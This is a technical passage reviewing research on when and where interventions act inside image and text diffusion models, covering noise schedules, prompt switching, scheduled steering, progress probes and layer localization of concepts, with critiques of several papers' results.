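An edit at step 3 acts on almost pure noise in a 50-step run but on a partly formed picture in a 4-step run. If the sampler spaces its steps evenly over 1,000 timesteps, each step in the 50-step run covers 20 timesteps, and step 3 takes the latent from 960 to 940. In the 4-step run, each step covers 250, and step 3 takes the latent from 500 to 250. In a flow-matching model without a shift, the latent at the start of step 3 is 96% noise in the 50-step run and 50% noise in the 4-step run. With a shift of 3, the figures are 98.6% and 75%.

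The same timestep can also correspond to different noise levels in different models. At timestep 500, an unshifted flow model mixes the clean latent and the noise in equal parts, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 weights the clean latent by 0.53 and the noise by 0.85. Rescaled to sum to 1, the Stable Diffusion weights give 62% noise.

The phrase "the first half of the steps" is misleading under a shifted schedule, because the steps are not evenly spaced in noise level. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) steer FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium towards drawing objects that these models tend to omit. They steer during the first 15 of 30 steps, after which the noise level is still 0.78 in FLUX and 0.76 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, so half the steps have covered less than a quarter of the noise range.

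Individual steps can differ even more. In a 50-step run of the small Wan model with a shift of 8, the first step lowers $\sigma$ by about 0.0025 and the last by 0.14, 55 times as much. Two five-step windows therefore use the same number of network passes but may remove very different amounts of noise. It is best to report the noise level at both ends of a step target, including when comparing early and late windows in Wan.

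### Why early changes last

With a simple sampler, the latent is the only thing that passes from one step to the next. An edit at step $k$ changes the predicted velocity by some amount $\delta_k$, which moves the latent by $\Delta_k \delta_k$, where $\Delta_k$ is the size of the step. Any further effect comes from the later steps receiving a different latent. For a small edit, the change in the finished latent is approximately

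$$\delta x_{\text{final}} \approx J_N \cdots J_{k+2}\,J_{k+1}\,\Delta_k\,\delta_k, \qquad J_j = I + \Delta_j \frac{\partial u}{\partial x}$$

where the matrix $J_j$ describes how step $j$ passes on a small change in its input. An edit at the last step has no such matrices in front of it, so it alters the result by $\Delta_N\delta_N$ and nothing more. An edit at step 2 of 50 has 48 of them, which may enlarge the change, turn it into something else, or cancel it. An early edit can thus disappear entirely. It has a large effect when it sends the latent towards a different image, because all the later steps then work on that image.

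A toy case shows when this can happen. Imagine a model whose training data consist of just two latents, $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, in equal numbers. Given a noisy latent $x$, the best estimate of the finished one is

$$\hat{x} = \mu \tanh\!\left(\frac{(1-\sigma)\,\mu\cdot x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

At high noise the tanh is close to 0, so the estimate is close to the average of the two possibilities, and a slight push can determine which one is generated. At low noise the tanh is close to $+1$ or $-1$, and each step pulls the latent towards whichever side it is already on, which undoes a slight push in the other direction. The change happens around the noise level where $(1-\sigma)\lVert\mu\rVert = \sigma$.

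*Critical windows* (2024) develops a theory of the narrow intervals of the denoising process in which a feature of the image becomes fixed. *Blink of an eye* (2025) calculates where these windows fall for several kinds of data. For two Gaussian clusters, the window lies around $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert$ on a logarithmic time scale, and its width does not grow with the number of dimensions. The paper also extends the theory to text models and finds that, for a simple discrete diffusion model, the window's width shrinks to zero as the text gets longer.

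Since $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is half the distance between the two latents, a difference that affects many entries becomes fixed at a higher noise level than one that affects few. The latent in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 entries. If $\mu$ is 0.5 in every entry, its length is 64 and the difference becomes fixed at about 98% noise. If $\mu$ is 0.5 in only 1% of entries and zero elsewhere, its length is 6.4 and the difference becomes fixed at about 86% noise. By this reasoning, whether a scene is in summer or winter should be fixed before whether a person is wearing glasses. Real images do not come in two versions, so the numbers are only illustrative, but the order is roughly right.

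Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, give a related explanation based on spatial frequency. Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while images have most of their energy at low frequencies, which carry broad shapes. Shapes therefore emerge from the noise before textures do. In images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, they found that the lowest fifth of the spectrum recovered faster than the rest, and that the outlines in the cross-attention maps approached those of the finished picture early in a 50-step run.

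They also consider why the prompt matters less near the end. The direction that makes a noisy latent $x$ more probable given a prompt $c$ has two parts:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x)$$

The last term points towards latents that fit the prompt better, and it becomes small once the fit is good. Removing the prompt late should then do little harm, and Yi and colleagues confirmed this. When they dropped it for the last 30 of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the new images had a CLIP similarity of 0.971 to the originals. Dropping it for the last 40 lowered this to 0.838. (They report a saving of over 27% in computation for dropping the last 20 steps, but their own table gives 18% for 20 steps and 27% for 30.)

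This explanation doesn't cover introducing a new prompt at a late step. The latent then fits the prompt badly, so the last term should be large, yet late insertions usually fail. The more likely reason is that little noise remains for the network to reinterpret. At low noise, its estimate of the finished image stays close to the input, so it is unlikely to add a hat to an almost clean picture of a bare head.

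*Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* (2023) adds different amounts of noise to a Stable Diffusion image of a cabin on a snowy mountain and measures the denoising error under several prompts at each noise level. The errors differ between prompts only at the noisier timesteps. At the cleaner ones, the cabin is already visible in the input and a wrong description makes almost no difference.

### Switching the prompt partway through

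*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of when particular concepts can enter an image. Its method, Prompt-Conditioned Intervention (PCI), changes only the prompt vectors. A run starts with a base prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person". At a chosen step, the software replaces it with "a realistic photo of an old person" and generation continues to the end. A vision-language model, Qwen-VL-3B, then answers a yes-or-no question about the finished image, in this case whether the person is old.

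The experiment repeats this for every switching point and for 100 random seeds. A model with 50 steps therefore generates about 5,000 images for one concept in one setting. The Concept Insertion Success at a switching point is the share of seeds with a "yes". Sammani and colleagues plotted it for about 800 concept descriptions, with each concept in eight contexts. The concepts included people, animals, objects, actions, materials, seasons, weather and artistic styles. The five models were Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, PixArt-alpha, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev.

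Their time axis $\tau$ runs from 1 at the start of generation to 0 at the end, so a high value means an early switch. They summarise each curve $C(\tau)$ by the latest switch at which insertion still succeeds at a given rate $q$:

$$\tau_q = \min\{\tau : C(\tau) \ge q\}$$

The two rates they use most are 50% and 70%. The distance between $\tau_{70}$ and $\tau_{50}$ shows how abruptly the opportunity closes.

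Style, time of day, weather, season and colour need the earliest switches in all five models. Age and gender come in the middle, and accessories such as glasses can usually wait longest. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, ethnicity can also wait longer than age or gender. The averages for accessories are:

| Model | 50% success | 70% success | Steps remaining at these points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 23 and 29 of 50 |
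| SDXL | 0.41 | 0.53 | 16 and 21 of 40 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 27 and 31 of 50 |

Even a pair of glasses usually needs about half the diffusion schedule. For physical traits in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the 50% point is at 0.69, with about 35 steps left.

The order broadly fits the idea that larger differences settle first, but colour is harder to explain. Sammani and colleagues class it as a global factor, although they ask the vision-language model about the colour of a table. A table may fill much of the frame, or colour may settle early for some other reason.

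The measurements seem fairly robust. Four vision-language models produced closely matching curves for animals, and rewording the prompts moved the curves slightly without changing their shape. However, yes-or-no answers suit the presence of glasses better than age, which is a matter of degree. The curve for age therefore depends partly on how old a person must look before the vision-language model calls them "old".

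The experimenters discarded seeds for which the base prompt already produced the concept, since the switch couldn't be said to have inserted it. Some concepts appear too often for this to work. Stable Diffusion 2.1 puts mountains into many plain "landscapes", for example. For such concepts, they also used the concept as a negative prompt during the base run. This steers the latent away from mountains before the switch, so mountains may look harder to insert late than they would be from a neutral start.

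How late a switch can work also depends heavily on context. In SDXL, a switch to "baby" works later in a playground than at a bus stop, and the reverse is true for "teenager". Hospital scrubs can be introduced later in a hospital scene than in a street scene, and the reverse is true for a suit. A horse in a living room needs an earlier switch than a cat does. A switch in artistic style can still affect a kitchen interior after it has stopped affecting a bowl of fruit, for which success falls to zero about halfway through. An unusual combination probably needs more of the scene to change. A half-formed living room, unlike half-formed countryside, may already have a sofa where the horse would go.

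Other words in the new prompt can also affect how late a concept can be inserted. In an experiment that inserted two concepts at once into Stable Diffusion 2.1, pairs such as "coat" and "snowy" behaved much as they did separately, but "female" and "sketch" could both be inserted at later steps together than either could alone. A concept's crossing point therefore depends on the scene, prompt and model.

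### Choosing a switching point to edit an image

PCI can also be used to edit images. The user generates an image, then repeats the run from the same seed and switches the prompt partway through. Switching early produces a strong edit but may rearrange the whole scene, while switching late keeps the scene but may leave out the edit. The curves can help the user choose a step that balances the two.

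Sammani and colleagues tested this on 88 pairs of base and concept prompts with 20 seeds each, giving 1,760 edits. They compared PCI with two existing editors, Stable Flow and null-text inversion combined with Prompt-to-Prompt (NTI+P2P). All three scores come from CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. Preservation is the similarity between the images before and after the edit. Text match is the similarity between the edited image and the new prompt. Direction measures how closely the change in the image matches the change in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

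| Method | Preservation | Text match | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTI+P2P | 0.8666 | 0.2215 | 0.0979 |
| Stable Flow | 0.8324 | 0.2152 | 0.0631 |
| PCI at 30% success | 0.9343 | 0.2125 | 0.1014 |
| PCI at 50% | 0.8885 | 0.2236 | 0.1387 |
| PCI at 60% | 0.8625 | 0.2289 | 0.1531 |
| PCI at 70% | 0.8353 | 0.2341 | 0.1678 |
| PCI at 90% | 0.7679 | 0.2449 | 0.1963 |

They recommend the range from 50% to 70% and claim that PCI beats both NTI+P2P and Stable Flow on every metric. Of the three settings they list in that range, this is true only at 50%. PCI preserves slightly less of the original than NTI+P2P at 60% and clearly less at 70% (0.8353 against 0.8666), though at 70% it still beats Stable Flow on all three scores.

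PCI also has one advantage over null-text inversion, in that it starts from an image whose seed and prompt are known, so it can replay the original run exactly up to the switch. Null-text inversion is designed to edit real photographs, so it first has to reconstruct a suitable noise trajectory.

### Was the concept decided at that step?

A crossing point is the deadline for one kind of intervention to change whether the person will be old. With a deterministic sampler, it isn't the step at which the person's age is determined, because the seed and prompt together fix the finished image before the first step unless an intervention changes it.

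The latest step at which a prompt switch still works depends on both how many steps remain and how clean the latent already is. In a ten-step run, a switch after step 3 gives the new prompt seven steps to act, while a switch after step 8 gives it only two steps and a cleaner latent to work on.

Suppose that all ten steps were equally important, but that glasses appeared whenever the new prompt was active for any three steps and the season changed whenever it was active for any seven. In PCI, switching prompts with three steps left would be enough to add glasses, while changing the season would require switching with at least seven left. The plot would show "early" and "late" concepts even though no step was special for either. The order in the real results could therefore partly reflect how many steps with the new prompt each concept needs.

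The slope of the curve helps only a little in isolating the effect of a single step. If $A_k$ is the success rate when the new prompt is active from step $k$ to the end, then $A_k - A_{k+1}$ is the gain from adding step $k$ to all the later steps. This is not the effect of step $k$ by itself, because the later steps may amplify a faint early change into a visible one.

A cleaner test keeps the length of the window constant. In the ten-step run, one could use the new prompt only at steps 2 and 3, 5 and 6, or 8 and 9, and the base prompt at the remaining steps. *Diffusion in Diffusion* (2023) reports an experiment of this kind, and *SOWing Information* (2024) reports it again. A model generates an image over 1,000 steps but receives a prompt for only 100 consecutive steps. The finished image matches the prompt best when this window is early and hardly responds to it when the window is late.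 Every run uses the prompt for the same number of steps, so timing must matter independently of the window's length.

This supports the general claim but not the detailed ranking. The experiment scores the match with the whole description, so it can't show whether season settles before glasses. Running PCI with fixed windows for both concepts would test that. A second version of the test should use windows that cover equal ranges of noise level, since windows with equal numbers of steps may not.

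Baek and colleagues always started steering at step 1 and varied when it stopped. On FLUX, with prompts that ask for two objects, accuracy was 0.82 without steering. Steering for the first 5 of 30 steps raised it to 0.88, 10 steps to 0.91 and 15 steps to 0.92. Continuing to the end added nothing. Late steps still seem able to introduce some things, since PCI can often add an accessory to an image in roughly the second half of the run. Later steering may have added nothing in Baek and colleagues' tests because the early steering had already worked.

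Whether an object is visible at a given step is also a poor guide to how much steering at that step can change it. At each step, Baek and colleagues checked whether the requested object appeared in the network's estimate of the finished image. The check agreed with the final image only 41% of the time in the early phase, because most objects were not yet visible, and 97% of the time in the intermediate phase. Yet the first five steps of steering produced more than half of the gain. If steering starts only once an object is visible, or visibly missing, the object is already harder to change.

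Deletion gives another reason to doubt that a single step determines whether the person looks old. Sammani and colleagues also switched the prompt in reverse, from "an old person" to "a person", and found that deletion tends to stop working considerably earlier in the run than insertion does. If one step determined age, both would stop working at the same step. Some of the gap comes from the wording, since "a person" doesn't specify someone young and an old person still fits the prompt. Switching between "a young person" and "an old person" in both directions would be a fairer test.

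Work on critical windows suggests a way to study the latent without varying the exposure to a new prompt. An experimenter can add noise to a finished image up to a chosen level, then denoise it many times with different random noise. Information about the glasses survived in the noisy latent if they nearly always return, but not if they return no more often than in fresh images. The noise level at which the rate of return falls shows when the latent comes to hold the feature, which is closer to what people usually mean by "decided".

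These boundaries can also depend on the sampler. In PixArt-alpha, Yi and colleagues dropped the prompt for the last 60% of the steps with two samplers. With DDIM over 50 steps, similarity to the original images fell to 0.744, and the score for matching the prompt fell from 28.2 to 19.6. With DPM-Solver over 25 steps, similarity was 0.911 and the prompt score fell only from 30.7 to 29.4. The network and the share of steps were the same, so it would be fairly accurate to say that the prompt is unnecessary after the first 40% of steps with DPM-Solver, but badly wrong with DDIM.

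### Do flow models settle concepts earlier?

Sammani and colleagues conclude that flow-matching models, represented by Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, need earlier insertions than the three older models, and that insertions stop working more abruptly in them. Architecture alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because PixArt-alpha is also a transformer and they group it with the older models, but the schedule is harder to rule out.

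Their formula spaces every model's timesteps evenly between 1,000 and 0. They also say they kept each Stable Diffusion model's original scheduler. These statements conflict for Stable Diffusion 3.5, because its usual scheduler shifts the timesteps towards high noise. Baek and colleagues' figure of 76% noise halfway through is close to the 75% that a shift of 3 would give. The axis $\tau$ could therefore be either the fraction of steps remaining or the actual timestep.

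The conclusion depends on whether $\tau$ is the fraction of steps remaining or the timestep. For accessories in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the crossing points of 0.46 and 0.58 correspond to about 59% and 68% noise, on the scale where the weights sum to 1. If $\tau$ is the fraction of steps remaining, the points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 correspond to 77% and 83% noise. Stable Diffusion 3.5 then needs the change at a higher noise level than 2.1, and the difference is larger than between the raw crossing points. If $\tau$ is the timestep, the points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 are 53% and 62% noise. It then needs the change at a lower noise level than 2.1, and the distance between the two points is about the same in both models.

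The formula supports the first reading, so flow models probably do determine accessories at higher noise levels. This doesn't show that flow matching is the cause, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 2.1 also differ in latent size, text encoders and guidance settings. At their usual image sizes, the latent in 3.5 has about seven times as many entries as the one in 2.1. In the two-image example, more entries make $\mu$ longer, which raises the noise level at which the outcome becomes fixed, regardless of how the model was trained.

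Running one flow model with shifts of 1, 3 and 8 would test the schedule directly. If the three curves overlap when plotted against noise level but separate when plotted against step number, the schedule explains the differences in step number. Testing the training recipe would require two models that share a latent space and a text encoder.

### Scheduling the strength of steering in language models

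Diffusion models can also generate text, and researchers studying these models have done more than switch interventions on or off. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of mask markers. At each step, it predicts a word or part of a word for every masked position and reveals some of these predictions, until no masks remain. The share of positions still masked serves as the noise level.

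In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) studied four diffusion language models (MDLM, SEDD, LLaDA and DREAM) with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations, picked out features associated with topic, sentiment and style, and recorded how the activations of these features rose during generation. In MDLM, the topic features had completed half of their rise after 2% of the process, and the sentiment features after 23%.

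The timing differs in the other models. In LLaDA, about 72% of the rise for sentiment happens in the first of eight equal blocks of steps, compared with 27% to 35% for topic and style. In DREAM, the entire rise for all three attributes happens in the last two blocks, which may be because DREAM started as an ordinary left-to-right language model. Topic therefore does not always emerge before sentiment, and all three attributes can emerge late.

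Zhou and colleagues use these profiles to set the strength of steering at each step. If $f_b$ is the share of the rise that happens in block $b$, every step in that block gets the strength

$$\alpha_b = \alpha\,\frac{f_b}{\max_{b'} f_{b'}}$$

so the busiest block gets the full strength $\alpha$ and a quiet one gets almost nothing. The reasoning comes from a budget problem. Let $s_t$ be how much a unit of steering at step $t$ shifts the attribute, and let the damage to the text be $\tfrac12 c_t\alpha_t^2$. The least damaging way to reach a given total shift $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$ is to set

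$$\alpha_t \propto \frac{s_t}{c_t}$$

If the damage rate $c_t$ is constant, steering should be strongest in the blocks where it has the most effect. At the extreme, if only one of eight blocks responds, steering only that block achieves $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times the shift of uniform steering for the same damage. If all blocks respond equally, scheduling has no benefit.

Neither $s_t$ nor $c_t$ can be observed directly, so the method assumes that features respond best to steering while they are rising. This assumption is plausible but uncertain, because early steps in FLUX have a large influence before the object is visible. A useful control would apply the same block strengths in a shuffled order, changing the timing of the steering but not the amount.

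The best settings for single attributes compare as follows. Confidence is a classifier's average confidence in the desired attribute, as a percentage. A language model rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Model | Confidence, constant strength | Confidence, scheduled | Fluency, unsteered | Fluency, constant strength | Fluency, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5 | 89.1 | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
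| SEDD | 97.7 | 89.1 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 95.0 | 84.8 | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| DREAM | 99.5 | 98.8 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.21 |

Scheduling succeeds most clearly in MDLM, where confidence barely changes and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, falls from 86.3 to 59.7. In SEDD and LLaDA, scheduling improves fluency but lowers confidence by about ten points. When the experimenters steered several attributes of DREAM at once, fluency was lower with the schedule (1.34) than without it (1.69).

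Scheduled steering has mixed results in comparisons at matched points. At equal confidence, it produces better text in 82.2% of comparisons. At equal $\alpha$, its text is at least as good in 97.5%, but this is weak evidence because the schedule then applies less steering in total. At equal text quality, it produces higher confidence in only 46.7%. A schedule with a better trade-off everywhere should do better on that comparison too. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, since several schedules reach the same maximum confidence. The results support scheduling as a way to limit damage to the text, but give little reason to expect stronger control.

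### A signal of progress inside the network

Unlike an image model such as Wan, LLaDA and DREAM receive no timestep, though they could in principle compute their progress from the number of masks. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by training small networks, called probes, to predict the share of revealed positions from the residual-stream vector at a single position. In LLaDA, the probes explained more than half of the variance at every layer and worked on revealed words as well as masks. Each vector thus contains information about the state of the whole text.

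To intervene on this signal, Rulli and colleagues sorted activations into 100 bins by progress and averaged them within each bin. During generation they subtracted the average for the current bin $p$ and added the one for a target bin $q$:

$$h' = h - \mu_p + \mu_q$$

Moving the signal towards the end of generation at layer 29 of LLaDA's 32 layers made the model's predictions more confident, and moving it towards the start made them less confident. Random changes of the same size had no consistent effect on confidence and altered the predictions about half as much. Steering within two dimensions reproduced the effect, while equally large changes outside those dimensions did not.

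The result shows that late layers respond predictably to this direction, but it is less certain that they use it to track progress through generation. States near the end of generation differ from earlier ones in many ways, including the model's greater confidence. Because the direction is the difference between two averages, it contains all of these differences, and adding it just before the output could raise confidence without changing any estimate of progress.

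By contrast, after a shift at layer 6, an early layer, the probes' readings drifted back towards their normal values in deeper layers, unless the target was extreme. The masks had not changed, so later layers could presumably recompute the correct value from them. Someone who altered the signal only in an early layer and looked only at the output might wrongly conclude that the model did not use it.

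The progress signal can cause errors in steering. Suppose we find a direction for "formal" by comparing activations from formal and informal texts, and the formal texts happen to have fewer masks. The direction will then include some of the progress signal, and adding it may make the model more confident as well as more formal. Using the same range of masking rates for both sets avoids this. Zhou and colleagues masked each example text at several rates before comparing the classes.

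## Targeting layers

A layer target is the set of blocks in which an intervention is active (the factor $b_l$ in the mask formula). Since each block has its own weights, researchers have used layer targets to look for where a model stores knowledge of a concept, such as Van Gogh's style. In several of these experiments, some blocks matter more than others for a concept, but it is much less certain that the concept is stored there.

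### Blocks, sublayers and the residual stream

"An intervention at layer 12" can refer to a whole block, to one sublayer inside it, or to the residual stream that leaves it. Bypassing block 12 of the small Wan model leaves the residual stream unchanged across that block, which removes three of the 90 sublayer contributions to the stream, while ablating only the block's cross-attention removes one.

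The residual stream after block 12 is a much larger target, because it contains the input patch plus all 36 contributions from the first 12 blocks. If copying it from a unicorn run into a horse run makes a horn appear, then the information needed for the horn was present by block 12, but any of the first 12 blocks could have produced it. Copying only what block 12 adds would be a more specific test.

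It also matters whether an intervention changes what a sublayer reads or what it writes. Multiplying the output of cross-attention in block $l$ by zero changes what the sublayer writes. For the prompt "the Batman walking through a desert", this removes everything that the block took from the prompt, including the desert. To change what the sublayer reads, one replaces the prompt vectors $c$ in this block with the vectors $c'$ for "a character walking through a desert". The sublayer still runs, and its contribution changes by

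$$\delta_l = \text{CrossAttn}_l(\text{norm}(x),\, c') - \text{CrossAttn}_l(\text{norm}(x),\, c)$$

Most of this difference should concern Batman, since the desert is in both prompts.

Changing the prompt in a block and ablating its feed-forward network can give opposite results. If a "Van Gogh" signal enters the residual stream at block 8 and the feed-forward network in block 20 turns it into brush strokes, then changing the prompt in block 20 does almost nothing. Ablating block 20's feed-forward network would remove the strokes.

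### Causal tracing in U-Nets

Early work on locating concepts changed layers' outputs. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. They first generated an image from a prompt such as "A dog in the style of Monet". In a second run, they added random noise to the word embedding for "Monet" so that the image no longer followed the prompt. They then repeated the corrupted run while copying one layer's activations from the clean run at every diffusion step. If this restored the match with the original caption, as measured by CLIP, they called the layer causal.

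Testing the U-Net's 70 layers in this way revealed causal layers in many places, most densely in the output blocks. The set of causal layers differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer could restore style but not objects, colours or actions, and the cross-attention layer in the middle block could restore only actions. The other cross-attention layers mattered surprisingly little, given that the prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention.

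The copied activations come from a run that was already generating the correct image, which makes the result harder to interpret. When Basu and colleagues added noise to the whole text embedding, restoring certain layers could still bring the image close to the original. A layer's clean activations can evidently contain enough of the image to make the prompt unnecessary. Restoring them shows that the information was present at that layer, but the layer may only have received it from earlier ones.

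A follow-up paper, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), found that causal tracing did not carry over well to other models. Only about 5% of SDXL's layers were causal, and DeepFloyd, another image generator, had no strongly causal layers in its U-Net. The paper therefore proposed LocoGen, which gives a few adjacent cross-attention layers a prompt without the artist's name, gives all the others the original prompt, and looks for the smallest window of layers that removes the style.

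These windows were small. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 8 controlled style, and two starting at layer 6 controlled objects and facts (such as who the president of the United States is). In SDXL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough to control style. DeepFloyd was again different, because the window depended on the prompt. It started at layer 6 for facts about the British monarch and at layer 12 for facts about the American president.

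Cross-attention is mostly unimportant according to causal tracing but controls style, objects and facts according to LocoGen. These results are compatible. Causal tracing restores one layer while every other cross-attention layer still receives the corrupted word, so it tests whether that layer alone is sufficient. LocoGen tests whether a few layers are necessary while all the others work normally. Two layers can be necessary for a style even if neither could produce it alone.

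### Ranking the blocks of a diffusion transformer

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, moved the search to PixArt-alpha, FLUX and SANA. Stable Flow, one of the image editors that Sammani and colleagues compared with prompt switching, had already identified a set of "vital layers" in diffusion transformers. Zarei and colleagues describe these layers as particularly effective for editing. A vital layer may matter to images in general without being tied to any particular concept, whereas Zarei and colleagues' method ranks blocks separately for each concept.

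They start with prompts that contain the concept, such as "the Batman" in various scenes, and record how much the concept's tokens contribute to the image in each block. The contribution of text token $j$ to image position $i$ is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\; v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \right\rVert_2$$

For each of the $H$ attention heads, $\text{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector, and $W^h_o$ is the matrix that turns the head's result into a residual-stream vector. The sum is token $j$'s contribution to the attention output, and the double bars denote its length. Unlike an attention map, this score also depends on the value vectors.

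The score still doesn't measure the vector's direction. A long contribution may point in a direction that later blocks don't respond to, or another token's contribution may cancel it. If the residual stream grows with depth, a vector of a given length also matters less in a late block than in an early one.

Zarei and colleagues average the scores over all image positions, then over prompts and random seeds, to get one score per block. They select the $K$ blocks with the highest scores. To test this selection, they generate images from the original prompts but give those $K$ blocks a neutral prompt that replaces "the Batman" with "a character". If Batman disappears from the images, they infer that the model encodes him in those blocks.

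In PixArt-alpha, the test only requires changing the input to cross-attention. FLUX has no separate cross-attention, so they run it once with each prompt and overwrite the text stream entering the chosen blocks with the one from the neutral run. This may affect more than $K$ blocks, because each FLUX block passes its updated text stream to the next. Unless the software restores the original stream afterwards, "a character" may replace "the Batman" in every later block too. They describe only the overwriting, so it is hard to know how literally to take their finding that two blocks are enough for a noticeable drop in FLUX's CLIP score for copyrighted characters.

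Their dataset has six categories: 1,108 artistic styles, 50 kinds of sensitive content (such as nudity and violence), 40 animals, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities and 20 landmarks. They use CLIP and the vision-language model LLaVA to check whether a concept is still visible. For styles they prefer CSD, a score trained to measure stylistic similarity.

### How many blocks a concept needs

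In PixArt-alpha, giving the neutral prompt to only 4 of the 28 blocks removed the style of about 80% of the artists. Pablo Picasso typically needed 6 to 8 blocks and Van Gogh about 12. The criterion was that the image should resemble one generated without any artist's name, with a CSD score above 0.82. (The paper calls this score a distance, but it has to be a similarity for the criterion to make sense.)

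Zarei and colleagues suggest that simple, abstract styles are localized in fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. Patrick Caulfield's style, which uses flat areas of colour, needs few blocks, while Monet's needs many. The evidence is rather informal. They grouped artists by the number of blocks needed and asked GPT-4o whether the groups matched known features of the artists' styles, but a language model can find a theme in many arbitrary lists of painters. Rating each style's complexity before looking at the number of blocks would be a better test.

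In FLUX, the neutral prompt reduced LLaVA's detection of landmarks, celebrities and copyrighted characters much more than its detection of animals. Zarei and colleagues conclude that knowledge of animals is spread over more blocks. But the categories also differ in how much a subject can change before it becomes unrecognisable. A giraffe is still recognisable with the wrong markings, but slight changes to Taylor Swift's features leave a generic blonde woman. Comparing two easily confused species would make the animal test about as strict as the celebrity test.

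The selected blocks form a narrow group in SANA and are more spread out in PixArt-alpha, although some PixArt-alpha blocks recur. Those blocks may respond strongly to any prompt. To show that a block is specific to Batman, one would also give it a neutral prompt while generating images of the Eiffel Tower and check that the tower still appears.

Differences between models also challenge the common view that early layers set the layout and later ones add texture, which *StitchEdit* (2026) describes as a consistent observation in diffusion transformers. If this view held everywhere, styles should depend mainly on late blocks in every transformer. The attention scores don't test this properly, since an early block can take in "Van Gogh" from the prompt and pass it to later blocks that produce the texture.

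### Would other blocks have worked as well?

Zarei and colleagues compared choosing blocks by attention contribution with a brute-force search in PixArt-alpha. For the search, they gave the neutral prompt to each set of six consecutive blocks (28 sets, counting those that wrap around from the last block to the first) and picked the set that removed the most style. This set lowered the CSD score by 0.0812, from 0.8481 to 0.7669, while the six blocks with the highest attention contributions lowered it by 0.0700. The CLIP score fell by 0.0232 with the set found by the search and by 0.0194 with the blocks chosen by attention contribution.

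The ranking thus achieves about 85% of the best run's effect with a fraction of the computation. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how much better the chosen blocks are than ordinary ones. If a typical run of six blocks lowered the CSD score by 0.06, the ranking would add little. The search had already produced the drop in score for all 28 runs, so reporting their average would have provided a control.

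The fine-tuning experiments have a similar gap. Zarei and colleagues trained 9 of PixArt-alpha's 28 blocks to generate a particular dog or other subject, and 5 blocks to remove the styles of 30 artists. The 9-block version followed prompts better than full fine-tuning and did less damage to other concepts. The 5-block version removed the styles about as well as full fine-tuning, ran 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. But training fewer weights usually does less damage to everything else, regardless of which weights are trained. Training 9 random blocks would show how much the choice of blocks matters.

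In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison for a different task. To reduce gender, age and racial bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5, they fine-tuned either cross-attention layers found by changing the prompt or randomly chosen ones. Their measure of gender bias fell from 0.564 to 0.515 with the selected layers and to 0.542 with the random ones. The selected layers also did better for age and race, but the gains were again small. Layers found by changing the prompt may therefore be only slightly better to fine-tune than random ones.

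### Details that the prompt leaves open

A prompt such as "a photo of a person" doesn't specify the person's gender, but the finished image usually shows a man or a woman. Attention contribution can't locate the layers that determine gender here because the prompt has no token for it. Zaleska and colleagues instead looked for layers whose activations predict how the image will turn out.

They recorded the activations while generating images from open prompts, then used a separate classifier to label each person as male or female. They averaged the activations over all image positions to get one vector per layer and step. For each layer and step, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If the probe is accurate, the two outcomes are easy to separate at that layer and step.

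In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes trained on activations right after self-attention were clearly more accurate than those trained right after cross-attention, and accuracy was highest near the middle block. Each probe's weights, scaled to length 1, also serve as a steering direction for the layer and step it was trained on.

They steered two to four self-attention layers in this way, starting after the first 15 steps, when the probes had become reliable. For gender, they steered the self-attention layer in the middle block and three in an early output block. This reduced the gender bias measure to 0.085, while steering after cross-attention in the same blocks only reduced it to 0.365. Steering after self-attention also left less bias than steering after cross-attention for age (0.273 against 0.612) and race (0.298 against 0.428).

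Zaleska and colleagues conclude that self-attention determines these open details by combining scattered hints in the initial noise into one consistent person. This is plausible because self-attention is the sublayer that can compare hints across the whole image, such as long hair in one part of the latent and a beard in another. But the probes are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear.

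With an open prompt, cross-attention outputs are weighted averages of the same prompt values whether the image will show a man or a woman, so only the weights can differ. Self-attention averages values from the latent, so its output reflects whatever the latent already contains. It would probably be easier to classify even if an earlier layer had determined the person's gender. The explicit prompts support this. When the prompt mentions a man or a woman, that information has to enter the U-Net through cross-attention, yet self-attention was still generally easier to classify. Separability therefore doesn't show which kind of layer introduced an attribute.

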